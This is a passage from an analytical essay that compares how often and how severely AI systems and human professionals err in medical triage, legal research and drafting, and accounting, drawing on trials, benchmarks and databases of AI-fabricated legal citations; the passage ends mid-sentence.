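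In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of error separately. Harm includes withholding care that a patient needs, and overburden is care that a patient doesn't need. The researchers asked five language models and ten physicians three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order a test or referral. They used the majority vote of three physicians as the correct answer.

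Some of the models looked as good as doctors when judged on accuracy. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%, even though each physician's vote had helped decide what counted as correct. But most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B had almost identical accuracy, at 89.9% and 89.7%. On whether patients should come in, the researchers also averaged each model's accuracy on those who should and those who shouldn't, giving the two groups equal weight. Qwen scored 91%, but Llama scored only 69%, so Llama did badly with one of the groups. On whether patients could manage at home, Qwen recommended less unnecessary care than several other models, but it did substantially more harm when the researchers changed the wording of some cases.

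Small changes in wording could push the models toward either error. In one case, a cancer patient had found it painful and difficult to swallow for a week. The researchers made the message sound slightly less certain, partly by changing "Is this a side effect" to "Is this likely a side effect." Physicians still wanted to see the patient and order tests, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations. In another case, a similar change to a message about stomach pain led all five models to order a test that the physicians considered unnecessary.

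To check that the new wording hadn't changed the medical facts, the researchers looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points and Qwen's by 13, while individual physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. These are old models, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording. But a test that uses one careful description per patient would not reveal this problem in any model.

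Making a system more cautious tends to reduce one kind of error but increase another. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 5.5% of emergencies, and those that missed fewer were more likely to overstate the urgency of other cases. This trade-off isn't always necessary. When the researchers corrected each chatbot's ratings for its usual bias, accuracy improved on newly written messages about the same cases, and the chatbots didn't miss more emergencies.

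A system can also make both errors often, recommending too little care for some patients and too much for others. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, which launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recognized a stroke, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in the same test the tool recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home.

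### The harm of inaction

Wu and colleagues respond to worries about harmful AI advice by comparing it with doing nothing. Patients in many places wait a long time for a specialist, and an untreated illness can get worse. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst AI system they tested reduced that share by about a third, and the best reduced it by more than 90%.

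The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject AI advice because it sometimes causes severe harm. Refusing to use the AI also harms people, and they are easy to overlook because no one records the advice they never got. The reply applies outside medicine too, since a taxpayer who can't afford an accountant may be better off with an imperfect AI letter than with none.

But doing nothing is a very weak baseline for a patient who already has a doctor. Each NOHARM case began with a primary care doctor asking for help, and that doctor would presumably have done something while waiting for the answer. The fairer comparison is with the 101 physicians' plans. Those results also support using AI, but they are F1 scores, which don't show how often an unaided physician's plan could cause severe harm.

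The right comparison also depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. If a chatbot persuades someone with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to wait a day when they would have gone straight to the emergency room, it is worse than no chatbot. Someone who planned to ignore the symptoms for a week could be better off with the same advice. A company that offers a triage tool would therefore need to ask people what they intend to do before letting them use it, and then find out what they did afterward.

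### What happened to patients

Ratings of potential harm only estimate what advice could do, so the strongest test is to follow patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) did this at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan health-care company. Most of the clinics' patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI that comments on their notes during a visit.

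Judged by expert ratings alone, the trial would have looked like a clear success. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and rated the AI group's work higher. The odds that an officer wrote an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the AI, and the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher.

The patients' results were much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others. The result was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

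The better plans may still have been useful. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Better reasoning about a cold may have no measurable effect on the patient. The officers also often disregarded the AI. In 1,000 visits that triggered its most serious alerts, experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe, but officers followed it fully in 19.5% of the visits. The experts judged 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

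In an earlier review of the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians looked directly for harmful advice in 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had consulted an AI based on GPT-4o. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of these, the officer's final notes included at least part of that advice. But the AI also removed or reduced a risk in the officer's own notes in 118 visits.

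By that count, the AI removed more risks than it added, though the count doesn't compare their severity. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the AI's advice. The officers could reject any recommendation but still accepted more than half of the harmful ones, at least in part, so a clinic can't assume that advice is safe just because a person has the final say.

Tests of AI that talks to patients directly are smaller. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) had Google's AMIE interview real patients before their appointments while a supervisor watched. No supervisor had to stop a conversation for safety. AMIE's list of seven possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. These results are encouraging for an AI that prepares information for a doctor, but a sample of about that size could easily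 contain no dangerous conversations even if one in 50 were dangerous.

A larger trial did find that AI saved lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI read ECGs and warned physicians about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The AI only identified high-risk patients and left treatment to the physicians, so we can infer little from the result about AI that writes whole treatment plans.

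The ECG trial could detect a difference because death was fairly common among its patients. In the Kenyan trial, only 31 patients died or went to the hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

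## Law: better drafts on average, and the errors that sink a case

The researchers in Kenya could check on patients after 14 days, but a faulty contract clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute years later. Comparisons of AI with lawyers therefore grade the work rather than its outcome. AI has scored well in them, but it is hard to tell from the scores which answers would have made a client lose the case.

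### AI and lawyers on the same questions

The best-known comparisons come from Vals AI, a company that tests AI on professional work. Its first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarizing documents, marking up contracts and building chronologies. AI beat the lawyers on four of them, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025). Lawyers scored 70.1% at searching the filings that US companies make to the securities regulator, which takes several steps. The only AI tool entered for that task scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

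Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research followed in October 2025. It put 200 questions about US law to three legal AI tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The lawyers came from one US firm, had experience researching client matters and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and form for 10%.

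The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vals AI reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of the questions, a win rate of 75%. But the lawyers received fewer scores of zero. According to Vals AI, this is because the lawyers' short answers were often right but left out parts of the reference answer, so they earned partial credit.

A zero for accuracy means the answer was either substantively wrong or missing. Two of the AI tools gave no answer a total of seven times. A lawyer who gets no answer does the research, but one who gets a wrong answer may pass it on to the client. Vals AI doesn't report wrong and missing answers separately, so the number of zeros can't be used as a count of severe errors.

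The reported margins are also inconsistent. The AI products led by an average of 31 points on the questions they won, and the lawyers led by 9 on those they won. With 150 wins and 50 losses, AI would be about 21 points ahead overall, but its actual lead was between 5 and 9. The 75% win rate may count questions on which the best AI product, rather than the average one, beat the lawyers.

The scoring rules can also rank a wrong answer above a right one. Each answer could earn three points for accuracy, three for sources and two for form. An answer that reaches the wrong conclusion gets no points for accuracy but still scores 50% if it earns full marks for sources and form. An answer scores only 40% if it reaches the right conclusion with significant gaps, mixes good sources with irrelevant ones and reads well. An answer that relies on a law that has since changed may lose only one point for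 sources, or about 13 percentage points.

One question was whether California lets a buyer cancel a sale made through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognized that it was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them mistook it for a question about real estate. On another question, about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofits, the lawyers scored 18% because they barely explained the exceptions, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. Either failure could hurt a client, but the average score doesn't reveal them.

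*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication and that the market-leading research tools did not take part. Vals AI's study therefore shows that some AI products can outscore practicing lawyers on research questions, but it does not show how the tools most firms already pay for would do.

The result also depends on which lawyer the AI is compared with. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study using Indian legal exams, found that leading models matched or beat past human pass marks on multiple-choice papers, but none matched the top human candidate on long written answers. The top candidate is a much higher standard than the average lawyer, so this finding is compatible with Vals AI's.

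### Longer tasks

Research questions are short compared with much legal work. In May 2026 Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, published a benchmark of more than 1,200 longer tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 criteria written by experts. Vaquill's *Autonomous Legal Research Agent Mode Explained* reports that Harvey considers a deal report covering eight of ten risks materially incomplete, and therefore not 80% useful.

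Scores depend heavily on whether a test gives partial credit or requires a model to meet every criterion. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best plain model met about 83% of the individual criteria in a June test. But the leading model met every criterion on only about 7% of tasks in May and 25% in October. On Legal Research Bench, which also requires every criterion to be met, the top score rose from 48% in July to 55% in October.

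A low pass rate doesn't prove that the work is dangerous, though. On Harvey's benchmark, a model fails a task if it misses just one of about 62 criteria, whether the missing item is a minor detail or a clause that lets the other side walk away from the deal.

The best models scored 58% on ContractBench, a test of contract review, and 50% on RedlineBench, a test of contract markup. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, a company that helped produce both tests. They give no lawyers' scores on the same contracts, so 58% could be better or worse than a firm's ordinary work.

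### Invented, misused and missing authorities

Legal advice is based on authorities, mainly statutes and court decisions. An AI can cite a case that doesn't exist, cite a real case for a point the case doesn't support, or miss a controlling authority, which is one the court has to follow.

Looking up documents before answering reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested research tools built on legal databases. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool 42%. The version published in 2025 put such tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). One example concerned whether a bankruptcy deadline is jurisdictional, meaning a court cannot excuse a late filing. A lawyer who wrongly believes it is may abandon a claim the court would still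 hear.

Those tools are now more than two years old. In Vals AI's study, the legal AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, but the study tested different products on different questions.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, compared how often eight generations of ChatGPT models invented cases. They gave each generation the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so the current rate may differ, but a firm can't assume that every upgrade reduces hallucinated citations.

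Even if few citations are false, many briefs can contain at least one false citation. If a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 6.57% chance of being false, the brief has a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation. At 1.23% per citation, the chance is 22%. In practice, false citations probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower both figures.

These rates leave out citations to real cases that don't support the claim. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells Westlaw, argues that such errors can be more dangerous than invented cases because everything about them looks credible. The company has a commercial interest in tools that check for them, but the argument is sound, because a reviewer who looks up the case will find it and may stop there.

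Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts mistakes by what it takes to catch them. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools.

| Mistake | What catches it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free database lookup | Most |
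| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case | 84.0% |
| A real case that a court has overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Not tested |
| A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not tested |

GPT-5 was much worse at spotting wrong page references, catching only 18.2%, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. More than half of its warnings were false alarms, even though half of the brief excerpts contained planted errors. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors.

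The test also covers only citations that appear in a brief, so it can't measure how often a reviewer would notice a missing one. In Vals AI's study, for example, one question was how many states required hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The answer was three, but none of the legal AI products found Colorado, which had passed a repeal of its program. Comparing two of those products' answers side by side would not have exposed the omission. The lawyers scored only 55% on the question.

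Graders often don't have time to check citations. Vals AI gave its graders reference answers so that they wouldn't have to research each question. If two memos cite ten cases each, and finding and reading the relevant passage takes five minutes per case, checking the citations takes 100 minutes, far longer than the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* spent on a comparison.

### What makes a legal error severe

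The severity of a legal error depends on what the client loses and whether anyone can still repair it. Some errors surface at once and others after years:

- Missed deadline: if a lawyer files a claim too late, the court will usually dismiss it, however strong it is. The client may find out within weeks, but by then it is too late to file on time.
- Waived right: US appeals courts generally won't consider an argument that a party left out of its opening brief. The client may not learn what the omission cost until the court rules, months later.
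- Sanction: a judge can fine a lawyer, remove the lawyer from the case or end the case altogether. The cause usually comes to light while the case is still going on.
- Unenforceable clause: a ban on working for competitors may be too broad for a court to enforce. The employer may discover this only when someone leaves, after hundreds of other employees have signed the same contract.

A memo can contain any of these errors and still read well. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A grader who hasn't read those filings can't tell that an argument is missing.

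The same error can also lose one case and be harmless in another. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin says that some lawyers win despite citing invented cases, because they were right on the merits. A needless concession gets no press coverage, but it can lose a case that the client should have won. A severity scale that always ranked invented citations as worse than needless concessions would be wrong for that client.

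### The public record of invented cases

Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The most famous case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had kept defending the fake decisions instead of correcting the record.

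A federal judge in New York went further, imposing case-terminating sanctions over false AI citations and ordering the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A client whose case ends this way can lose without a ruling on the merits.

The database can't give an error rate because Charlotin counts decisions about fabricated material, not all the filings that people prepared with AI. Its 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, but only 0.023% of 10 million. The count is also incomplete, because it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

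Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers, but warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most reported incidents involve consumer chatbots rather than commercial research platforms, but this may partly reflect how many more people use chatbots.

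The count has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and there is some indirect support for this. Zhang and colleagues found that people without lawyers took part in 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners in fiscal 2025, up from a range of 9.5% to 12.1% over nearly two decades. If that growth continued into 2026, the count fell even as more people at risk of filing invented citations went to court.

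But some of the errors may only have become harder to see. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotes or misstatements of law. The database is skewed toward errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but a party whose brief missed the controlling case may lose without the decision mentioning AI.

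### Lawyers miss things too

Lawyers also overlook clauses, cite cases wrongly and misjudge when to settle. The AI checker that Liu and colleagues built found more than ten human typos in citations from briefs filed before 2022. Some lawyers make much worse errors. In November 2026 Ohio's supreme court suspended a lawyer indefinitely over four AI-invented cases and other violations. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the lawyer owed more than $647,000 in judgments for failings such as neglecting clients' matters.

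Comparing AI with an ideal lawyer who never misses a deadline would therefore be unfair. Vals AI's results also suggest that many clients would get a more complete answer from AI. The results don't show whether AI or lawyers make fewer severe errors, because the study didn't count severe errors for either.

Defenders can also reply that invented citations, the most notorious AI error, are among the easiest to catch. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's article, offers software that checks every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million. A law firm could use it as a critical-error gate, holding back any brief until someone has confirmed that every cited case exists. An AI that occasionally invents cases could then be acceptable for drafting.

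A person would still have to check the warnings. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 129 genuine citations returned no result in the same free database, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of them as false. The person also needs enough time. In a Delaware case, a brief cited invented authorities, and the local lawyer said it had arrived at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A lawyer's signature on a filing doesn't prove that it was fully reviewed.

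Omissions can't be caught with a simple lookup, as bad citations can. To discover that a memo missed the controlling case, someone has to research the question again, which could use up much of the time the AI saved. A second AI could do the research cheaply, but several tools can miss the same thing, as they did with Colorado.

AI can help people check work that is more standardized. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial on debt-collection cases that creditors win because the defendant never responds. Reviewers worked faster and more accurately with an AI assistant that highlighted and cited the relevant passages. This is good evidence for using AI to support a reviewer on a well-defined task, but it doesn't show that the reviewer or the AI would notice an argument missing from an unusual case.

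A law firm could test for such omissions with its own closed files, because it knows which arguments and deadlines turned out to matter. It could give the original documents to the AI and to lawyers who hadn't worked on those files, then count what each missed. The firm should choose files that never became public, since a model's training data may include the outcomes of published cases.

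## How often and how badly human experts err

An AI that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the person it would replace, so a fair comparison needs to measure how often and how badly both err. Evaluations that report win rates rarely measure this for the professionals. GDPval's graders, for example, recorded how severe the AI's failures were but not the professionals'. Medical researchers have counted expert errors directly, and their estimates range from about 2% to more than 60%. Much of that range comes from differences in how they looked for errors and whose cases they examined.

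### How researchers find doctors' mistakes

Researchers use four main methods, and each overlooks some errors:

- Record review: clinicians reread patients' files and judge whether a doctor missed a chance to make the right diagnosis. They can't see a symptom that the doctor never wrote down.
- Second reading: another expert interprets the same scan or tissue sample. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong answer.
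- Planted cases: doctors diagnose written cases whose answers the researchers already know. This makes errors easy to count, but the error rate depends on how hard the chosen cases are.
- Later outcomes: researchers look for patients who became seriously ill soon after a doctor sent them home. They overlook patients who recovered despite the error.

*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimated that 12 million US adults a year experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite the same number of wrong diagnoses in their case for unreviewed AI. In the 2014 study, software sorted about 210,000 primary care visits by what happened in the next 14 days, and two reviewers then read a sample of records from each group.

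| What followed the visit | Errors found in the sample | Estimated errors in all such visits |
|---|---|---|
| An unplanned hospital stay | 141 of 674 visits (20.9%) | 227 |
| An unscheduled return visit | 36 of 669 visits (5.4%) | 795 |
| Neither | 13 of 614 visits (2.1%) | 4,104 |

Reviewers found errors ten times as often in the records of patients who ended up in the hospital as in the records of uneventful visits. But uneventful visits were so common that they account for 80% of the estimated errors. The estimate for those visits is based on only 13 errors, so their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

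The error rate also depends on the denominator, since the same errors come to about 2.4% of visits or 6.3% of the clinics' patients. After adding missed cancers and allowing for adults who don't see a doctor, the researchers estimated that such errors affect 5% of US adults a year. They counted an error only if the doctor already had enough information to make the diagnosis or investigate further. A test that counts every wrong diagnosis by an AI is stricter, so comparing its result with the 5% would favor the doctors.

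Hospital patients are sicker, and newer estimates of diagnostic error among them are higher. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals and found diagnostic errors in 52 (15%). The errors harmed 43 of those patients. Five suffered major harm, which covers death, permanent disability and life-threatening events.

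That 15% depends heavily on how the reviewers settled their disagreements. Working separately, both found an error in only 18 patients, about 5% of the total. Most of the other errors came from 48 cases that they disagreed on and then resolved in meetings with senior colleagues. Comparing the 15% rate with NOHARM's count of severe AI errors, which requires a unanimous rating, would favor the AI.

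In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) estimated diagnostic errors from later outcomes alone. They took 302,837 emergency hospital stays by older Americans with one of ten dangerous conditions and checked whether an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. Some of those earlier visits had nothing to do with the illness, so they subtracted the usual rate of such visits among similar patients. That left potential errors before 3.2% of the stays, or 5.3% when they looked back 30 days. They call the errors "potential" because they had no access to the medical records.

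Doctors' miss rate was 2.1% for one kind of bleeding in the brain and 15.6% for spinal abscess, a pocket of infection in the spine. But *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites a miss rate of 62.1% for spinal abscess. An AI that missed 30% of these abscesses would do so about twice as often as doctors by the first figure and about half as often by the second.

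*Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* cites error rates of 2% to 5% for radiology and pathology, where the diagnosis comes from looking at an image, and up to 15% for fields such as emergency and family medicine. But a low error rate can hide many misses if most scans are normal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumor, and a radiologist misses 15 of the tumors and raises 15 false alarms. The radiologist is wrong about 3% of the scans but has missed 30% of the tumors.

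If a second radiologist disagreed about those 30 scans, we would know there was a problem but not who was right. Researchers studying emergency departments have a similar difficulty. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* measures how often the two diagnoses differ, because it is hard to define an error in a measurable way.

Estimates of harm vary even more than estimates of error. Singh and colleagues judged that about half of the errors could lead to severe harm, which would be about 2,500 adults per 100,000 each year. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites a British estimate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year in primary care. Diagnostic errors cause around 60% of these, or about 21. The countries and definitions differ, but a gap of more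 than a hundredfold suggests that most errors that could do severe harm don't. Since NOHARM also measures potential harm, comparing its results with recorded injuries from doctors' errors would make AI look far worse than it is.

### Confident experts

Experts might be safer than their error rates suggest if they knew when to ask for help. Ashley Meyer and colleagues tested this by giving 118 physicians four planted cases, two easier and two harder, as described in Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013). The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

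The researchers chose the cases, so the 5.8% figure doesn't measure accuracy in ordinary practice. The small drop in confidence is more worrying. Physicians who felt more confident also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who were confident but wrong could miss a chance to catch the mistake. A clinic can't assume that its doctors will ask for a second opinion on the cases they are most likely to get wrong.

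Lawyers are overconfident too, though less so. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked US lawyers with a case heading for trial to name the minimum result they would count as a win and estimate their chance of getting it. The 481 lawyers whose cases ended during the study put their chances at 64% on average, but 57% met their goals.

The gap between estimate and outcome was larger for the most confident lawyers. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 81% but succeeded 63% of the time. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Years of practice made no difference, nor did listing reasons they might fail before giving an estimate.

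Faulty memory may help explain why experience didn't make the lawyers more accurate, because those who wrongly remember meeting their goal have no reason to be less confident next time. After their cases ended, 66% said they had met their original goal, although only 57% had.

### Fewer errors, larger losses

Misjudging a case can lead a client to turn down a good settlement. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, examined 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after the two sides failed to settle. They counted a side as having made an error if the result was no better for it than the other side's last offer.

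| | How often they erred | Average cost of an error | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | 61.2% | $43,100 | $26,400 |
| Defendants | 24.3% | $1,140,000 | $277,300 |

The last column is the product of the first two. Defendants erred less than half as often as plaintiffs, but their errors cost about ten times as much when averaged over all cases. On average, plaintiffs who erred turned down $48,700 and won $5,700, while defendants who erred refused to pay $770,900 and ended up owing $1.9 million.

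Earlier studies of California cases by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud also found that plaintiffs erred more often, in 61% and 65% of cases, compared with 25% and 26% for defendants. Judged by error rates alone, defendants would look like the better decision-makers.

But an error in this sense is a gamble that lost, and it may still have been a good gamble. Across all the cases in the paper's results, plaintiffs received an average of about $536,000, after refusing offers that averaged about $112,000. Refusing was usually an error, but it paid off on average because a minority of plaintiffs won very large awards. Defendants also paid less on average than the roughly $667,000 that plaintiffs had demanded.

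These averages leave out legal fees, which may have wiped out some of the gains. In *Making the right decision at mediation*, Gage (2009) makes the same point about the plaintiffs' losses. The study also excludes cases that settle or end before trial, which are the great majority, so it can't show how often lawyers and clients misjudge settlements in general. A law firm that tested an AI on settlement advice would still need to add up what clients gained and lost, because an AI that told every plaintiff to accept the last offer would have been right in 61% of these cases but cost the plaintiffs a lot of money overall.

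### The accountants' 37%

The October 2026 accounting comparison is the clearest recent evidence of AI making fewer mistakes than qualified people. Barton's 12 licensed accountants averaged about 37%, while leading models scored at or near 100%. The accountants usually took 30 minutes to three hours per task, while Claude Opus 5 always took less than ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

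The tasks were simplified, the sample was small and Mercor is a commercial AI data company, so an independent replication would help. The accountants' score of 37% may reflect only a few mistakes, since one overlooked number could spoil several later answers. The study also doesn't show how many of those mistakes a colleague would have caught before the books closed, or how much they would have cost.

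The model could also fail on rare occasions, despite its perfect record. A model that failed one attempt in 30 would have about an even chance of completing all 20 without an error. Barton's results are a strong reason to let AI search the files and fill in the table, but a firm would need many more attempts to find out whether the model sometimes makes a disastrous mistake.

### If the AI errs less, should it be allowed?

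Some people argue that AI should be allowed wherever it makes fewer errors than professionals do. They have a point, since requiring perfection only from the AI would leave people with the service that makes more errors.

But whoever makes fewer errors can still do more harm, as the example of the defendants in California shows. The AI and the experts also have to be compared on the same cases. Marx and colleagues found errors in 20.9% of patients with three or more active conditions and 8.8% of the rest. An AI with an error rate of 12% on the healthier group would do worse than the doctors did on that group, even though 12% is below their overall rate of 15%.

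A better version of the argument would allow the AI wherever it does less total harm than the professional, perhaps by a small safety margin, when both are measured the same way on the same cases. This version is hard to fault for one client choosing between an AI and an accountant. A firm, a regulator or an insurer also has to consider what kinds of errors occur and whether they all happen at once.

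### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

The most common errors of doctors and AI are fairly similar. In the Swiss hospitals, doctors failed to consider the right diagnosis, or took too long to consider it, in 40 of the 52 patients with an error. In one case, they treated a red, swollen leg as an ordinary skin infection and blamed the patient's overnight decline on a blood clot in the lungs. The next morning, the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue. Most of the severe AI errors in NOHARM were also omissions.

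AI makes some mistakes that supervisors of people rarely have to look for, such as citing a law that doesn't exist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. When the models answered in their own words, only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The others were the wrong provisions or didn't exist. The models' answers usually addressed the question, but those that scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness.

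This is a problem for a partner used to supervising junior accountants. A junior who doesn't understand a question may ask for help or write a vague letter. The partner learns to read vague letters closely, but an AI's letter can be clear, relevant and wrong. Human warning signs aren't reliable either, as Meyer's overconfident physicians showed, so the partner shouldn't assume that a junior who sounds calm is right.

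### One mistake, many clients

A person's mistake usually affects their own clients, while a flaw in a widely used model can affect everyone who asks the same question. One model, for example, omitted the deadline for selling Anna's condo from every answer it gave.

Suppose 10,000 clients need a letter that mentions such a deadline. If accountants forget it 2% of the time, independently of each other, about 200 clients get a bad letter. Suppose instead that the same AI writes all the letters, and there is a 1% chance that it always omits the deadline and otherwise it never does. The expected number of bad letters falls to 100, but there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 are bad.

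Having every error come from one source can also be an advantage. Once someone discovers the flaw, the developer can fix it for everyone, and firms that kept records can find the affected clients and warn them. Nobody can correct thousands of accountants so quickly. But discovering the flaw may take longer if nobody is reading the letters.

People also repeat each other's mistakes. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis before and after Testing* (2021) reports that practitioners overestimated the probability of disease before testing in every scenario they were given. Both people and AI models share errors, but to different degrees. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.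 The human figures come from earlier research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Switching to another company's model gives limited protection against errors, because models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

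When language models make the same errors, they can keep an applicant from getting an interview anywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but others may have been rejected by every firm because the models misjudged them in the same way.

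### Second opinions and insurance

A second opinion is useful only if the second expert tends to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of serious errors, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

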